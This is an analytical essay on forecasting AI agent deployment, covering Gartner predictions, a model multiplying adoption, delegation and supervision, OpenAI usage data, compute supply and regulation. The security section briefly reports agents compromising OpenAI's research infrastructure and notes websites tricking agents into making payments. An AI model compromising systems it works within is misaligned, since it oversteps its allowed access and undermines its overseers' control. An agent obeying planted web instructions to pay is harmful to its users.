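The first prediction could come true without anyone using an agent. If a firm has 100 applications and 40 of them gain an agent that the staff ignore, the firm has reached 40%. Because the prediction is "up to" 40%, any lower figure would also fulfil it. The count also depends on whether renamed chatbots qualify as agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agents" had real ones, according to Cyprus Mail.

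Gartner's forecast of up to 40% for 2026 is also higher than its forecast of one third for 2028. The two can be consistent if "up to 40%" was a ceiling or if "applications" and "software" mean different things, but taken separately they give different impressions of how fast Gartner expected agents to spread.

The prediction that over 40% of projects will be cancelled is compatible with rapid growth. If firms started 100 projects in 2025 and 300 more over the next two years, then cancelled 45% of the total, they would still have 220 at the end of 2027, more than twice as many as they started in 2025. The National CIO Review's headline on the prediction changed "over 40%" to "most".

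AI 2027's forecast of computing power has held up best so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI 2027 forecast the total stock rather than sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Supply is easier to forecast than demand, partly because data centres take years to build. AI 2027 also forecast a quantity that other researchers measure.

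### Users, tasks, output and unapproved actions

"Agent deployment" could mean the number of people who use agents, the number of tasks they delegate, the resulting output, or the number of actions agents take without approval. These measures can move in different directions, and so can counts and shares. Suppose a firm's agents do 1,000 tasks this year, 20% unsupervised, and 5,000 tasks next year, 10% unsupervised. The unsupervised share has halved, but the number of unsupervised tasks has risen from 200 to 500.

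A simple multiplication links three of the factors:

**share of all tasks that agents do unsupervised = share of workers who use agents × share of those workers' tasks that they delegate × share of delegated tasks that nobody supervises**

"Nobody supervises" here means no person approves the steps or checks the result. The two cases below illustrate how the uncertainty builds up.

| | Low case | High case |
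|---|---|---|
| Workers who use agents | 20% | 60% |
| Share of their tasks that they delegate | 5% | 30% |
| Share of delegated tasks that nobody supervises | 10% | 50% |
| **Delegated tasks as a share of all tasks** | **1%** | **18%** |
| **Unsupervised tasks as a share of all tasks** | **0.1%** | **9%** |

The high case has three times as many users as the low case, but 18 times as much delegated work and 90 times as much unsupervised work. Two forecasters who agreed that 60% of workers would use agents could still differ 30-fold on unsupervised work if they used the table's low and high figures, respectively, for the remaining factors. Adoption is the factor with the best data, while very few surveys cover supervision.

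The multiplication assumes that users and non-users have equally many tasks. It also gives the wrong answer if a forecaster averages across people instead of tasks, because people who delegate more may also supervise less. Suppose two workers have 100 tasks each. One delegates 50 and leaves 30 of those unsupervised, while the other delegates 10 and supervises them all. Agents do 30 of the 200 tasks unsupervised, or 15%. But the two workers delegate an average of 30% of their tasks and leave an average of 30% of their delegated tasks unsupervised (60% for one and 0% for the other), and multiplying those averages gives only 9%.

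Gartner's forecast that agents will make 15% of daily work decisions is higher than even the high case, but a decision can be much smaller than a task. An agent that sorts 200 emails makes 200 decisions while doing one task. Gartner's forecast could therefore be right even if agents do very little of the work that people care about.

Output needs its own forecast, because delegated work doesn't always lead to a finished product. In the study of developers on GitHub, AI tools increased commits much more than releases.

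### OpenAI's staff as a leading indicator

OpenAI's employees use agents more than almost anyone, so they may show what other workers will do later. Among its legal and recruiting staff, for example, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month.

Johnston and colleagues write that use at outside organisations in mid-2026 looked much like use at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. This suggests a lag of roughly six to twelve months. By June 2026, Codex accounted for over 90% of use in almost all of OpenAI's departments. If other organisations followed the same path, they would reach that share between about December 2026 and June 2027. In June 2026, though, Codex accounted for 1.9% of the average legal worker's use at those organisations.

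That schedule is probably much too fast, because OpenAI's staff had training, encouragement and no usage limits. The gap between OpenAI and other organisations was also widening among the heaviest users. At the 99th percentile, the time agents ran each day rose by nearly 88% at OpenAI between April and June, and by about 25% among organisational users elsewhere during the study period.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days that comes to over $150,000, which is more than most office workers earn. Few other employers would pay for this much use. OpenAI's lawyers presumably use much less, but like the researchers, they don't have to justify the cost.

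Encouragement explains only part of the growth. Spending per researcher was fairly flat in early July and then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model can raise use sharply even among people who already had training and free access. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that researchers' spending has recently doubled about every month. This can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would take the median from $600 to about $2.5 million a day.

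The researchers also show that people can delegate a lot while staying involved. By August, their agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' output, although planning also takes fewer tokens than writing code. OpenAI's experience therefore supports high forecasts of delegated work, at least where agents are free to use, more than it supports high forecasts of unsupervised work.

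### The electrification of factories

Switching to a new tool is usually faster than reorganising work around it. Johnston and colleagues illustrate this with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. When factories first adopted electric power, many replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same layout. Productivity rose more when they used smaller motors, which let them rearrange the factory floor and change the order of the work. These changes took decades to spread, partly because redesigning a plant was expensive.

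An insurer that has an agent draft every claims decision but keeps the same forms, queues and sign-offs is like a factory that replaced its central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same layout. The insurer counts as an adopter and may use a lot of tokens, but it might not settle claims much faster. The comparison with electrification is therefore a better reason to lower a forecast of output than a forecast of users.

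Johnston and colleagues think agents may spread faster than electric power did because firms can try new ways of working at little cost, without replacing buildings or machines. A small example comes from OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

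However, cheap experiments don't remove obstacles such as old software and unclear liability. OpenAI's pace is a more plausible guide for work that one employee can change alone, such as drafting a contract, than for work that several departments or firms must change together. Those joint changes will probably take years, even if they don't take decades.

### Computing supply

People may want more agents than companies can run. Forecasters should therefore estimate demand and supply separately and expect deployment to follow the smaller of the two.

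*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Demand may have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold for a model of a given size. Agents strain that capacity further because they often work with long inputs, such as a large collection of code. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second from requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million from requests with 128,000, so each output token from the longer requests takes up about 40 times as much capacity.

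The tenfold estimate relies heavily on tokens that companies processed, so they must have had enough chips to do it. Epoch AI suggests that smaller and more efficient models made this possible. A shortage would therefore probably raise prices and tighten limits for the best models, while everyday users moved to cheaper ones. Anthropic had already reduced usage quotas at peak hours.

There could also be too much capacity by the end of 2027. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If AI companies sold a fifth of this computing power at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenue kept growing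 fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would have to fall, or the companies would have to use more of the chips for other purposes, such as training models.

A shortage in 2026 could be followed by a glut in 2027. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies that order chips during a shortage may not be able to use them until much later.

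Cost matters for individual buyers too. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* calculates that 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 each if optimised. This case is extreme, but it shows why a company can't let everyone on a $20 plan run an agent constantly. The problem should shrink over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

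Companies may release agents in stages, as OpenAI did with dots, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a jump in users after access widens as a sudden change in demand.

### Security incidents and regulation

Security problems can reduce supply suddenly. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model because of possible cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59% the following week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

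This evidence comes from training and research, so it's only indirect evidence about products. If customers also switch to another agent when a company restricts one, an incident should lower the forecast for that agent much more than for agents in general. A problem shared by many agents, such as websites tricking them into making payments, would be harder to avoid by switching.

Different regulations can also affect different quantities. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider a 60-to-90-day wait before much more capable models help to improve future ones. Such a wait could delay better agents, but it wouldn't directly stop firms from giving more work to the agents they have. A law that made firms liable for every unapproved payment might have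 little effect on the number of users but a large effect on the number of unsupervised actions.

### What should change a forecast

The table lists some evidence that should move a forecast over the next year or so. The thresholds are rough judgements.

| Forecast | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Muse's retention after three months is close to its two-week figure of 23% | Retention drops to a few percent, or weekly users fall when advertising slows |
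| Delegated tasks | By mid-2027, the average legal worker outside AI companies generates over 20% of their output tokens with agents | The share is still below 5% |
| Output | Firms that use agents settle more claims or release more products per worker | Drafts and code pile up while they wait for review |
| Unsupervised actions | Firms stop approving routine payments, or insurers cover agents' mistakes at a low price | Firms bring back approvals after losses and keep them when better models arrive |
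| Supply | The cost of a completed task falls and companies relax usage limits | Companies ration their best agents, or security restrictions last for months |

Higher prices alone don't show whether a shortage of data centres is limiting deployment. If use keeps growing after a price rise, people probably want more agents than companies can run, and deployment should speed up when new data centres open. If use falls sharply, much of the earlier demand depended on companies selling agents below cost, and new data centres won't speed up deployment unless they also make agents cheaper.
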